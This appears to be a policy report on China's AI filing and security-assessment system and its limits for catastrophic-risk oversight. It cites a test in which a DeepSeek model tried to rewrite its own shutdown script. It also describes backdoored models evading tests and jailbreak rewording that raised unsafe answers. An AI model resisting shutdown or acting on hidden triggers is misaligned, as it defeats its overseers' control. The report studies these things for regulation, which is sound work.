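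This reading is uncertain because Article 22 defines providers as those who offer generative AI services through programmable interfaces "and other means", and a regulator might stretch those words to cover a download that people in China can reach. Current debate in China suggests that the rules do not yet cover such downloads. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scholar's proposal to require a security assessment for frontier open-source technology and to keep the most sensitive technology closed. The proposal would be less necessary if the Measures already required an assessment before publication. Cheung and Wang say the idea has not reached legislation, though the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described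 the new export controls as "not the end of open weight".

The state could still intervene. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is sure that Beijing can stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3. This inference about their attitude is reasonable, but it does not show that anyone tested those models for dangerous abilities.

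Filing a chatbot first would solve only part of the problem, because a hosted service can have filters that a downloaded model lacks. In a Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate internal approvals for a hosted service and for open weights. The distinction is sensible, but it is company policy rather than a legal duty.

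### How much the gaps matter in practice

Nearly all the leading Chinese developers run public services, so they already have to deal with the CAC. By November 2025 Tencent had 33 entries in the algorithm registry, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19, by Pi and colleagues' count. Contact seems to continue after launch, according to Bit Wise, and Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. A company that depends on its chatbot would probably also answer an informal question about an unreleased model. Regulators may therefore know more about models covered by the internal-use exemption than the text of the rules suggests.

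But the regulator can be familiar with a company without overseeing each of its models. DeepSeek first appeared in the registry in June 2024, before the model that made it famous came out in January 2025. The entry shows that the company had dealt with the regulator by then, but not that officials had examined that model. The inspection powers in Article 19 concern generative AI services, so a company would have some legal basis for refusing to answer questions about a model used only inside its own laboratory.

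Some developers may also avoid the procedure or put it off. Bit Wise suggests that the hurdles for consumer products could push companies towards business customers, or lead them to launch abroad while they wait for approval at home. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 Chinese models that the news outlet 36Kr counted in May 2024, and may never have intended to offer them to the public. Probably few of these models were near the frontier, so for now their absence from the procedure matters less than when the big companies' models are checked.

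A company that files every public product can still use a new model internally for months before it applies. The argument from public services therefore works well for models being prepared for release to Chinese consumers, but poorly for the period before that. It also depends on companies continuing to offer their best models to the public. If a company kept its strongest model for its own researchers, the CAC could not learn what that model could do from the company's past filings.

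## Following a model through algorithm filing and generative AI filing

Suppose a company in Guangdong has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the mainland public as a chatbot. It must complete two procedures, which Chinese lawyers call the "dual filing system" (双备案制), according to Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several such lawyers. Algorithm filing dates from 2022 and consists of online paperwork. In generative AI filing, which began in 2023, officials try out the chatbot before the public can use it.

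Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only a security assessment and the existing algorithm filing, so someone who read only the law would not learn that the generative AI filing exists. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice came first and that formal law may follow.

### Algorithm filing

The company first identifies itself on the CAC's filing website. Pi and colleagues write that it submits a business licence, identity documents for the legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, a signed commitment, and proof that the website or app has the usual internet licence or record. Officials have to accept this information before the company can file the algorithm itself, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies.

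The company then submits technical information, including the model's architecture and data sources. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) pieces together many of the requirements from screenshots in the registry's user manual. A company must name every open-source and self-built dataset used for training, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found that the government did not appear to get the code, although some observers had assumed it would.

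The company also uploads a security self-assessment. The CAC has different templates for seven kinds of algorithm. The one for generative AI services covers risk mitigation, users' rights, content management, model security and data security. Pi and colleagues find that the generative AI templates concentrate on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Finally, the company describes the product, including how many people use it each month and how it protects minors.

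The list is long, but Bit Wise's sources described the procedure as relatively easy and largely a formality. Pi and colleagues likewise classify the official review as a procedural check. The 2022 provisions let a company file up to ten working days after launch, which suits a register but would be too late for a safety check.

At first, officials may also have lacked the expertise to do more. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors in one meeting because CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail.

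Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app, so in practice the company may need to file before launch despite the ten-day allowance.

### The paperwork for generative AI filing

The second procedure was demanding from the start. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes reports of more than a hundred pages in 2023 and calls the assessment the "toughest hurdle" before launch. The older assessment, which online services had submitted since 2018, generally took officials less than a month to approve. Zhong Lun's lawyers also struggled to identify the legal basis for the new assessment.

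By the end of 2025 the paperwork had become fairly standard, to judge by Zhiqing Rican's *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a filing guide for companies by a team of Chinese practitioners. The company gets an application form from the CAC's provincial office and returns it with five attachments:

- The self-assessment report gives the company's own findings on its training data, the model's answers and its safeguards. It follows GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended national standard, and ends with a conclusion on whether the service complies with the Interim Measures.
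- The service agreement sets out the rights and duties of the company and its users, including how the company handles personal data and complaints.
- The data annotation rules are the instructions for the people who label training data. They also cover how the company trains these workers and checks their work.
- The keyword blocking list contains words that the service will intercept. The guide recommends at least 10,000, and Guangdong wants at least 200 for each of 17 risk categories.
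- The test questions are those the company used to check the model's answers and refusals. In Guangdong they must cover 31 risk categories.

On the form, the company describes the model's functions, its training data and the computing resources that run it. It must also state whether the chatbot is meant for settings such as medical information, psychological counselling, automatic control or critical infrastructure. As the guide describes it, the form has no heading for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

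The guide estimates about five months of preparation: one for data, two for training and two for adjustments and internal tests. It also lists empty assessment reports as a common mistake. Some barely address the required points, and others misstate where the training data came from. Even a hundred-page filing may therefore contain little useful evidence.

### Testing by officials

In Guangdong, two or three employees from the company's product, compliance and algorithm teams first take its chatbot to a preliminary test in person. The company receives the filing materials only if the chatbot passes. Beijing's office also tests the chatbot on site before it hands over the application form.

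The company must then give the authorities test accounts. Guangdong asks for 20, ten with the chatbot's safety filter and ten without it. Guangzhou's guide also mentions both kinds of account.

For frontier safety, the unfiltered accounts may be the most valuable part of the procedure. A filter can hide what a model can do, and a stolen or downloaded copy may not have the filter. An official with an unfiltered account could check whether the model itself would explain how to grow a pathogen. The check would be incomplete, because the model may have been trained to refuse such questions when asked plainly. There is also no evidence that officials ask them. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that it would put content first.

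The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own tests. If it is not satisfied, the company has to correct the paperwork or retune the model and submit again, sometimes several times. Once satisfied, the office sends the application to the central CAC, which brings in experts, consults the industry ministry and the police, and tests the chatbot again. A successful company receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list.

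Bit Wise's lawyers disagreed about some of these steps. Some thought companies started the process, while others thought it always began with a request from the CAC. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models or merely forwarded documents. The later practitioners' guide suggests that both sides had seen part of the process. It states that either the company or the authorities can start a filing, and the five provinces and cities it describes in detail all test the chatbot before sending the application on. Procedures still vary locally. Zhejiang, for example, gives feedback on a trial set of documents before it accepts the final stamped version.

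The guide also leaves unclear who does the CAC's testing. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced it to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. An assessor would want to know, because a laboratory that specialises in political content may have nobody who can judge an answer about virology.

The procedure has become lighter for some companies. One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. That August, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

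Registration, the lighter route for apps that call a filed model unchanged, requires no self-assessment report. The provincial office still tests the app, according to the practitioners' guide, and a company that fine-tunes the filed model has to go through the full procedure. Registration saves officials from assessing the same model repeatedly, but it separates models by whether the authorities have already seen them, not by how risky they are.

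### Is it a licence?

Bit Wise contrasts two scholars who disagreed about whether the system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote, citing lawyers, that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices "instead of obtaining a license". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that regulators were treating the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

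If Zhang is right, the CAC might learn about a dangerous chatbot but be unable to keep it offline. Sheehan's account implies that the CAC can keep it offline, a power that none of the four frontier laws in the EU and the American states clearly provides.

Sheehan accepts that Chinese filing systems have not traditionally worked this way. The authorities also use them for construction projects, published books and car colours. Most of these systems require only basic information, and they are explicitly not licences.

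For generative AI filing, the later evidence supports Sheehan's view. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described repeated rounds of changes before approval, and the practitioners' guide describes tests at two levels of government. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant, which completed the procedure in November 2025, as "approved for operation" after a review by several national authorities. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval", though they studied its design and could not observe how officials verify what companies submit.

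Zhang was describing practice in late 2023, which may have been a temporary relaxation. Or the lawyers may have meant an early form of registration, which also goes through local offices. That explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Zhang wrote of companies registering their security assessments, and an app that only calls a filed model does not need to submit an assessment report.

Even if generative AI filing works like a licence, its legal form matters. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. A company could therefore be stuck for months, presumably without ever receiving a formal refusal it could challenge. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing. The CAC could probably relax them without amending the Interim Measures, so a foreign government that relied on them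 would have to keep checking that the CAC still required them.

### What the filing figures can show

The public list has grown quickly. In August 2024 an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) put the number at more than 190 models, according to Yicai Global (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 filed services at the end of that year, 238 of them new in 2024. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals.

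| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | More than 190 | Not given | Yicai Global |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 | Zhiqing Rican |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Filings roughly doubled and registrations more than tripled in the last year of the table. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, up from 73 in the same months of 2025, and 224 applications completed registration, up from 35.

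At that pace, the central CAC approves more than two services a day, weekends included. Either it has a lot of testing capacity, in-house or hired, or many of the tests are brief or automated. A short test may be enough for a customer-service bot built on a familiar model, but it would be a poor way to examine the country's most capable model. The totals don't show whether the most capable models get more attention.

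Subsidies may also contribute to the growth, since local governments across China pay companies for completing the procedure. Jiaxing, for example, offers a one-off payment of 1 million yuan, and Shanghai's Xuhui district offers each company up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations. A company may therefore file a minor product it would not otherwise have launched. A local government that pays for successful filings also has an interest in their success, although the central review limits how far a province could lower its standards.

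Outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate from these figures, because the CAC publishes only successful applications. The list for September and October would look the same whether 133 companies had applied and all had passed, or 400 had applied and 267 had given up or were still retuning their models. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need the number of applications and the outcome of each. Even then, the rate would depend on how they counted a company that passed on its fourth attempt.

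Comparing the list with the total number of Chinese models doesn't solve the problem. About 45% of the models in 36Kr's May 2024 count had completed filing, but the developers of many others may never have applied.

A high refusal rate also wouldn't prove much about frontier safety, since the CAC might be rejecting chatbots over political content. The reasons for refusals matter more for comparability than their number, but the CAC publishes neither.

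### What an outsider can see

A public entry in the algorithm registry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its purpose and a filing number. It also has a short description of how the algorithm works, but it is often too vague to be useful. Sheehan and Du cite the entry for the "hot search" feature of Weibo, a social media platform. According to the entry, the algorithm adds up measures of popularity and multiplies them by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could mostly have guessed.

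The CAC announces generative AI filings separately from algorithm filings. Provincial offices publish theirs first, and the central CAC compiles them from time to time. Pi and colleagues note that outsiders cannot search the algorithm registry online and have to download batches of entries as Word documents.

A foreign assessor can still use these records to check whether a named chatbot has completed the procedure, because companies must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Researchers can also use them to study the industry as a whole. For example, Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the organisations in the algorithm registry had filed only one algorithm.

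It is much harder to tell which version of a model the officials tested. Companies have ten working days to report changes to the information they filed, but in September and October 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one change among more than 1,200 filed generative AI services. Chatbot developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates evidently do not appear as changes. Companies may file some new models as new services, and officials may hear of others informally. An outsider who finds a chatbot on the list therefore cannot assume that anyone in government tested the model it now uses.

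The public does not see the most useful evidence, which includes the dataset names, the self-assessment reports and the results of official tests. Sheehan attributes the secrecy of the registry to concern about trade secrets. Safety also justifies some of the confidentiality. A company that knew the officials' questions could train its model to pass the test, and detailed results from a test on biological weapons could help an attacker. But these reasons would not prevent the CAC from publishing the subjects it tests or the number of models it has held back.

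The British register has almost the opposite strengths. It contains details of the models, data, performance and risks of algorithms that government bodies use, and anyone can search it. But no regulator verifies the entries. Pi and colleagues describe a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. According to its entry, published in 2022, an impact assessment would be done before deployment, but it was still missing in 2025. The police had put the tool on hold by then, but the entry did not mention this.

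The British register shows that publication and official checking are different things, though it does not cover private frontier models and so is not an alternative form of frontier oversight. China's system involves much more checking, but outsiders mostly cannot verify how good that checking is.

### Power to stop, independent checking and evidence

China's rules are strongest on the power to stop a release. The Interim Measures are binding, and in practice the CAC can keep a public chatbot offline until the company changes it. The main weaknesses are that the testing procedure has a thin legal basis and does not cover some models, such as those a company uses only internally. It is also unclear whether the CAC has ever blocked a release because of a catastrophic risk.

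Independent checking looks stronger in Chinese practice than under California's SB 53, which requires none. Chinese officials use the chatbot themselves, normally at both provincial and central level, and at least some of them can use it without the filter. These testers are independent of the developer but not of a government that wants to control political speech, which matters if that aim determines what they look for. A foreign assessor also cannot check the testers' competence without knowing who they are. China therefore formally meets this criterion, but the evidence available to outsiders does not establish that anyone checks for catastrophic risk.

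A Chinese provider must submit test questions, findings about its training data and a working product, which is much more than SB 53 requires developers to disclose. But how useful this evidence is for frontier safety depends on which risks GB/T 45654-2025 requires companies to test for.

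## Reading what the security assessment measures

A company that files a chatbot in China must report how the model and its training data performed in a set of tests. TC260 first described those tests in TC260-003, in February 2024. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 succeeded that document on 1 November 2025 and kept nearly all of its numbers.

Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight fall under content that violates "socialist core values", nine under discrimination, five under commercial violations and seven under violations of other people's rights. The remaining two risks are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Most of the numerical tests measure how often these risks appear in the training data or in the model's answers.

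### From technical document to national standard

The new national standard ranks higher than its predecessor, TC260-003, but treats some of the earlier requirements as reference material. TC260-003 put the test sizes and pass marks in its main text and listed the risks in a normative appendix, which made the list part of the requirements. The May 2024 draft of the national standard, in CSET's translation, moved the test sizes and pass rates to an appendix "for reference". The final version returned only one of these, the 90% pass rate for the model's answers, to the main text. The contents page of the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), marks both appendices as informative (资料性). A company that missed the 95% mark for refusals could therefore argue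 that it had only departed from a reference method, though a provincial office might not accept that argument.

The final text omits several duties that appeared in earlier versions. TC260-003 required anyone who built on another company's foundation model to use one that had completed filing. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* predicted that this would hurt the many Chinese start-ups that relied on Meta's Llama 2. The May 2024 draft dropped that rule, a ban on training with information that Chinese cybersecurity rules block, and a clause on long-term risks such as AI-made biological weapons. The draft kept a requirement to assess the supply chain for chips and software, but the final text dropped it.

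Responsibility for the report also became less personal. For an in-house assessment, TC260-003 required the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of its legal part to sign, but the new standard does not.

On the other hand, the new standard adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and a section on models that run on the user's device. The test questions must now cover every language the service supports. The standard also describes how to check each requirement, what result to expect and when to record a failure. TC260-003 had let a company conclude that it "partially" met the requirements, as long as it explained the shortfall.

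### Why companies follow a recommended standard

Some Chinese standards promote good industry practice, while others serve as provisional rules that regulators favour and companies widely follow. Geopolitechs put TC260-003 in the second group because no other official document explained in any detail what the assessment under the Interim Measures involved. GB/T 45654-2025 has since taken over that role.

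The standard is hard to avoid because it explains how to prepare four of the five attachments to the application form. China Briefing (2026) adds that state-owned companies may write recommended standards into their tenders.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites a finding from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%. The published numbers are therefore better read as a minimum.

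### Screening the training data

The assessment begins before the company has collected any data. The company must take a random sample from each proposed source, which could be a website, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection, and may not train on the source if the share exceeds 5%. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to the first 29 of the 31 risks, which leaves out the two about inaccurate and unhelpful answers.

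The limit applies to the source as a whole. A forum with pornography in 4% of its posts would pass, but the company would still have to filter the posts before training. A collection of virology papers should pass easily, since the 29 listed risks don't include scientific knowledge that someone could use to make a weapon.

All the data then goes through a filter, which may use keywords, classification models (software that sorts text or images into categories) or human checks. To test the filter, people examine at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images. At least 96% must be free of the listed risks, so up to 160 items in a sample of 4,000 can contain them. Software also checks at least 10% of each type, and 98% of those items must pass. TC260-003 required 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, so a company whose model handles text, images and video has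 to check more items under the new standard.

Much of the remaining work concerns where the data came from. According to the reference methods in CSET's translation, an assessor checks at least:

- 10% of the records from the 5% test
- 10% of the open-source datasets, for their licences
- 1,000 items that the company collected itself, for collection records, and another 100 for signs that the owner had forbidden collection
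- 10% of the purchase records for commercial data
- 10% of the user inputs used for training, or 1,000 of them, for the users' permission
- 1,000 items known to contain personal information, or 10% of them, for consent, with a separate check of the same size for sensitive personal information
- 4,000 items from the whole training set for personal information that the company had missed, and 4,000 more for sensitive personal information

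The standard also covers the people who label data. An assessor examines at least ten sets of task records to confirm that nobody reviewed their own work. A second person must approve every label meant to make the model safer, but only a sample from each batch of labels that teach it ordinary tasks.

It is hard to know how closely companies follow these requirements. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright were difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing suggested that companies could hide data that broke the rules. An official who tests a finished chatbot can't easily tell which websites its training data came from.

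### The keyword list and the question banks

The next tests cover the words the service blocks and the answers the model gives. The table shows the minimum sizes and pass marks, which are the same in both documents.

| Tool | Minimum size | Update | Sample and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 in total; 200 for each "core values" risk and 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly | None |
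| Content questions | 2,000 in total; 50 for each of those 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly | At least 1,000 questions per check; 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 in total; 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly | At least 300 questions; 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 in total; 20 for each topic | No interval set | At least 300 questions; no more than 5% refused |

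The company uses the keyword list to filter training data and to screen what users type. The minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500 keywords, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 7,500. Guangdong's demand for 200 keywords on each of the 17 risks would raise that total to 3,400.

In the content test, people and software each judge a model's answers to at least 1,000 questions. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. Each check has a 90% pass mark, so a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. TC260-003 treated keyword checks and classification models as separate tests of 1,000 questions each, whereas the new standard combines them into one software check.

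The refusal tests require a company to show that its model answers legitimate questions as well as refusing those it must refuse. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would do very well. The legitimate questions include ones about China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. For a specialised model, questions on subjects outside its field can count as ones to refuse.

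The company writes the test questions and normally grades its model's answers itself. It may hire an outside assessor, but people in the industry told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost no company did. That may have changed, since China Briefing reports that firms now offer filing and assessment services for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) per filing. After the company's assessment, officials run their own tests.

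### Monitoring and updates after launch

After launch, the company must monitor what users type for attempts to attack the model or steal data. It must have emergency plans and enough staff to monitor a service of that size. It must promptly fix any problems it finds and retrain the model where necessary.

The company must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the new standard lets each company set and announce its own. For models that run on a user's device, the company must include a module that reviews the output and keeps logs, and must update its keyword list when the device is online.

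A company must carry out a new in-house assessment after an "important" update, but neither document defines "important", even though the standard elsewhere suggests that users should need no more than four clicks to stop a company from training on their inputs. A company therefore has to decide for itself whether a model that suddenly writes much better computer code needs new tests, most of which would not measure that ability.

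### What a pass rate can show

A high pass rate is good evidence that a model seldom gives bad answers to questions like those in the test, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 random prompts. The chance that 2,000 independent prompts produce no dangerous answers is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. On average, they would produce two, which would give the model a pass rate of 99.9%, far above the required 90%.

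The problem grows quickly as failures become rarer:

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 prompts show none | Chance that 2,000 prompts show none | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 81.9% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99.8% | About 3 million |

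A chatbot that fails once in a million prompts would fail about ten times a day if it answered 10 million prompts daily. Developers cannot practically test billions of prompts before launch, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely individual prompts are to produce a bad answer and uses the most dangerous ones to predict what will happen at a larger scale. The Chinese standard doesn't call for any such estimate.

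An average also gives every failure the same weight. A rude remark about someone's age and working instructions for a nerve agent would each count as one bad answer. This simplification is tolerable for many products, because one bad answer does little harm and the company can correct the model later, but not when a single answer could contribute to mass casualties.

Neither document sets a separate pass mark for each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 content questions in a bank were about terrorism, a model that failed all 50 and answered the rest well would score about 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank were about terrorism, a model that answered those 20 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of about 96%, and would usually pass.

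The calculation above makes the test look better than it is in one respect, by assuming that the prompts are a random sample of what users will type. In fact, the company chooses the questions, and if none concerns pathogens, even a million would reveal nothing about how the model handles them. The choice of questions can also change the score considerably. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four recent Chinese models on a separate set of Chinese safety questions. Qwen3.5 did best, giving unsafe answers 11% of the time, and Kimi K2.5 did worst, at 28%. All four would have missed a 90% pass mark on that set, although the paper's definition of "unsafe" differs from the standard's. The paper also found that refusal rates alone did not explain which models were safer.

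The wording of the questions matters too. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) put 2,303 questions to 20 models and judged the answers against TC260-003. Most of the questions came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard. The researchers then reworded questions, first telling the model it had a dangerous character, and then also forbidding it to refuse.

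| Average share of acceptable answers | Original question | Dangerous character | Refusal also forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 97.0% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Other models | 88.6% | 75.4% | 61.4% |
| All models | 92.8% | 87.1% | 76.0% |

The Chinese models held up well under pressure, with an average of just above 90% acceptable answers. This suggests that their training against forbidden content taught them more than memorised refusals. But two simple additions roughly tripled their rate of unacceptable answers, from 3.0% to 9.4%, and a real attacker would try more than two.

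The marking is also uncertain. Three legal experts independently labelled 249 of the answers for Cui and colleagues, and their agreement score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model close to the pass mark could therefore pass with one group of markers and fail with another.

Attackers make rare failures much more common by searching for them. If every rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 versions would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A program could try that many in an afternoon, and an attacker who learned from each failed attempt would need fewer. Bit Wise points out that the question-bank tests do not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The standard requires companies to watch for attacks after launch, and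 officials may try some before launch, but the pass rate is weak evidence of how a model would hold up against a determined attacker.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation differs

For catastrophic risk, testers need to know what the model could do for a skilled or persistent user if its safeguards failed. A dangerous-capability evaluation tries to find this out. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe three kinds:

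- Knowledge tests contain questions about, for example, how to handle a dangerous virus. They are cheap to run, but a model can know the facts without being able to guide someone through the work.
- Agentic tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps, such as breaking into a test network. They show whether it can plan, notice its mistakes and keep going.
- Human uplift studies measure how much the model helps people compared with the other tools they already have. Researchers might give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless laboratory task.

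Under GB/T 45654-2025, refusing to explain how to make a bomb is the right answer, but in a capability evaluation the refusal is an obstacle because it hides whether the model could explain it. Testers may use a version without safety training, retrain the model to stop refusing, or look for prompts that get past its safeguards. They give the model good tools and many attempts, as an attacker would, and care more about its best result than its average.

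The two methods can therefore rank models in opposite orders. A weak model that tries to help with a weapon but gets the chemistry wrong would do badly in a content test, though it poses little danger. A highly capable model that always refuses would pass, but its pass rate would be irrelevant if someone stole its weights and removed the refusals.

Capability evaluations can miss dangerous abilities if testers don't try hard enough to elicit them, and uplift studies are slow and expensive. Capability evaluations also don't show whether the safeguards on the finished product work, so a regulator needs to test both abilities and safeguards.

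The detailed thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 measure a model's responses to prompts, and none of them varies with the model's capabilities. Zhang and colleagues accept that China's current rules mainly target content and security harms, not catastrophic risk, but they are too generous in reading these thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. The thresholds do show that Chinese regulators are comfortable with numerical tests before launch, which would make a capability threshold a smaller step.

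Chinese institutions can already run tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute that tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One concern in the report was how often non-professionals could produce complete attack code, which is close to a measure of uplift. GB/T 45654-2025 does not require a company to measure anything similar before filing. The fourth criterion for frontier oversight is the evidence demanded of developers, and China requires results on some safeguards but none on dangerous abilities.

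### Parts that help with severe risks

Some of the assessment would still be useful to a regulator worried about catastrophe. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any outside filtering, so it is also relevant to stolen or downloaded copies. However, a copy's new owner could train away its refusals.

The search for backdoors is relevant to loss of control as well as sabotage. A model with a hidden trigger could behave well throughout testing, because ordinary questions would probably never set it off, and then act against its operator's wishes. The standard requires regular checks and a record of what the company did about any backdoor it found. It doesn't prescribe a detection method, so the rule's value depends heavily on the company's skill.

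Monitoring can catch a persistent attacker whom pre-launch tests would miss. Someone who tries hundreds of versions of a request for a nerve agent leaves a pattern in the logs, and the company can suspend the account before one version works. But the company has to be looking for such requests, and it cannot monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

The standard also requires extra protection where a service is used in critical infrastructure or automatic control. This addresses a real hazard, because a model that runs part of a power grid could do serious damage even without an attacker. But the requirement is loosely worded: the measures must suit the level of risk, and the company makes the first judgment about what that means.

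The two-sided refusal test would also work well for biology and chemistry. A regulator could require models to refuse requests for help with weapons while still answering students' questions about vaccines or pesticides. Companies already have the staff, question banks and marking procedures to test for this.

TC260 could add a 32nd risk, help with weapons of mass destruction, without redesigning the assessment. Companies would then have to write at least 20 questions about it, train their classification models to recognise it, and count the answers towards the overall pass rate. That would be an improvement, but 20 questions and a 90% average would be far too weak a test. Such a risk would need its own pass mark, attempts by experts to break the safeguards, and a separate test of what the model can do without them.

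## Separating political content control from catastrophic-risk safety

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind China's security assessment, lists subversion, age discrimination and leaked trade secrets together and applies a single pass rate to all of them. An assessor has to examine the items separately to find out how much of the list would help prevent a catastrophe. Chinese drafters don't always separate political content control from catastrophic-risk safety. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft standard on training data, notes that the drafters' idea of safety included both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

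### A sorting procedure

An assessor can put each requirement through four steps:

1. Name the harm. Who or what would suffer if companies ignored the requirement? If it covers several different harms, split it.
2. Delete every political item, and ask whether the rest would make a catastrophe less likely.
3. Ask whether the requirement changes what the model can do or only what it says.
4. Give the requirement one of four marks.

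The marks are:

- Political: it protects the state's authority, unity or image, or official control over public debate.
- Ordinary consumer protection: it protects particular people or businesses from harm on a limited scale, including people who never used the product.
- Dual-use: it has another purpose but would also reduce a catastrophic risk.
- Catastrophic-risk: it names such a risk as its target.

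For example, a ban on explaining how to make explosives protects people from injury and works just as well without any political items. It changes only what the model says and would count as dual-use.

The third step doesn't affect the mark, but it helps show how useful a requirement is, since someone who steals a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The mark also doesn't indicate a requirement's legal force.

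### The 31 risks

Applied to the appendix of GB/T 45654-2025, in CSET's translation, the procedure gives this result:

| Mark | Risks | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 4 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; false and harmful information |
| Ordinary consumer protection | 24 | Ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or anything else (nine risks); breaches of intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, fair competition or other commercial rules (five); violations of a person's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information or other rights (six); inaccurate answers; unhelpful answers |
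| Dual-use | 3 | Terrorism and extremism; danger to someone's physical or mental health; other content that the law prohibits |
| Catastrophic-risk | 0 | None |

The zero is the most certain number in the table, because no entry mentions biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or loss of control. Some of the other numbers depend on difficult classifications. Content that endangers national security could include instructions for attacking a power grid, but the same entry covers harm to the national image, so it counts as political here. "False and harmful information" would be consumer protection if it meant only scams and fake cures, but officials could also apply it to unwelcome news.

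The entry on terrorism covers promoting terrorism, which is closer to propaganda than to technical help. It still counts as dual-use because a company would probably put its questions about bombs there. A generous assessor might also count the entry on national security and inaccurate answers from a model that controls machinery, which would bring the dual-use total to five of the 31 risks.

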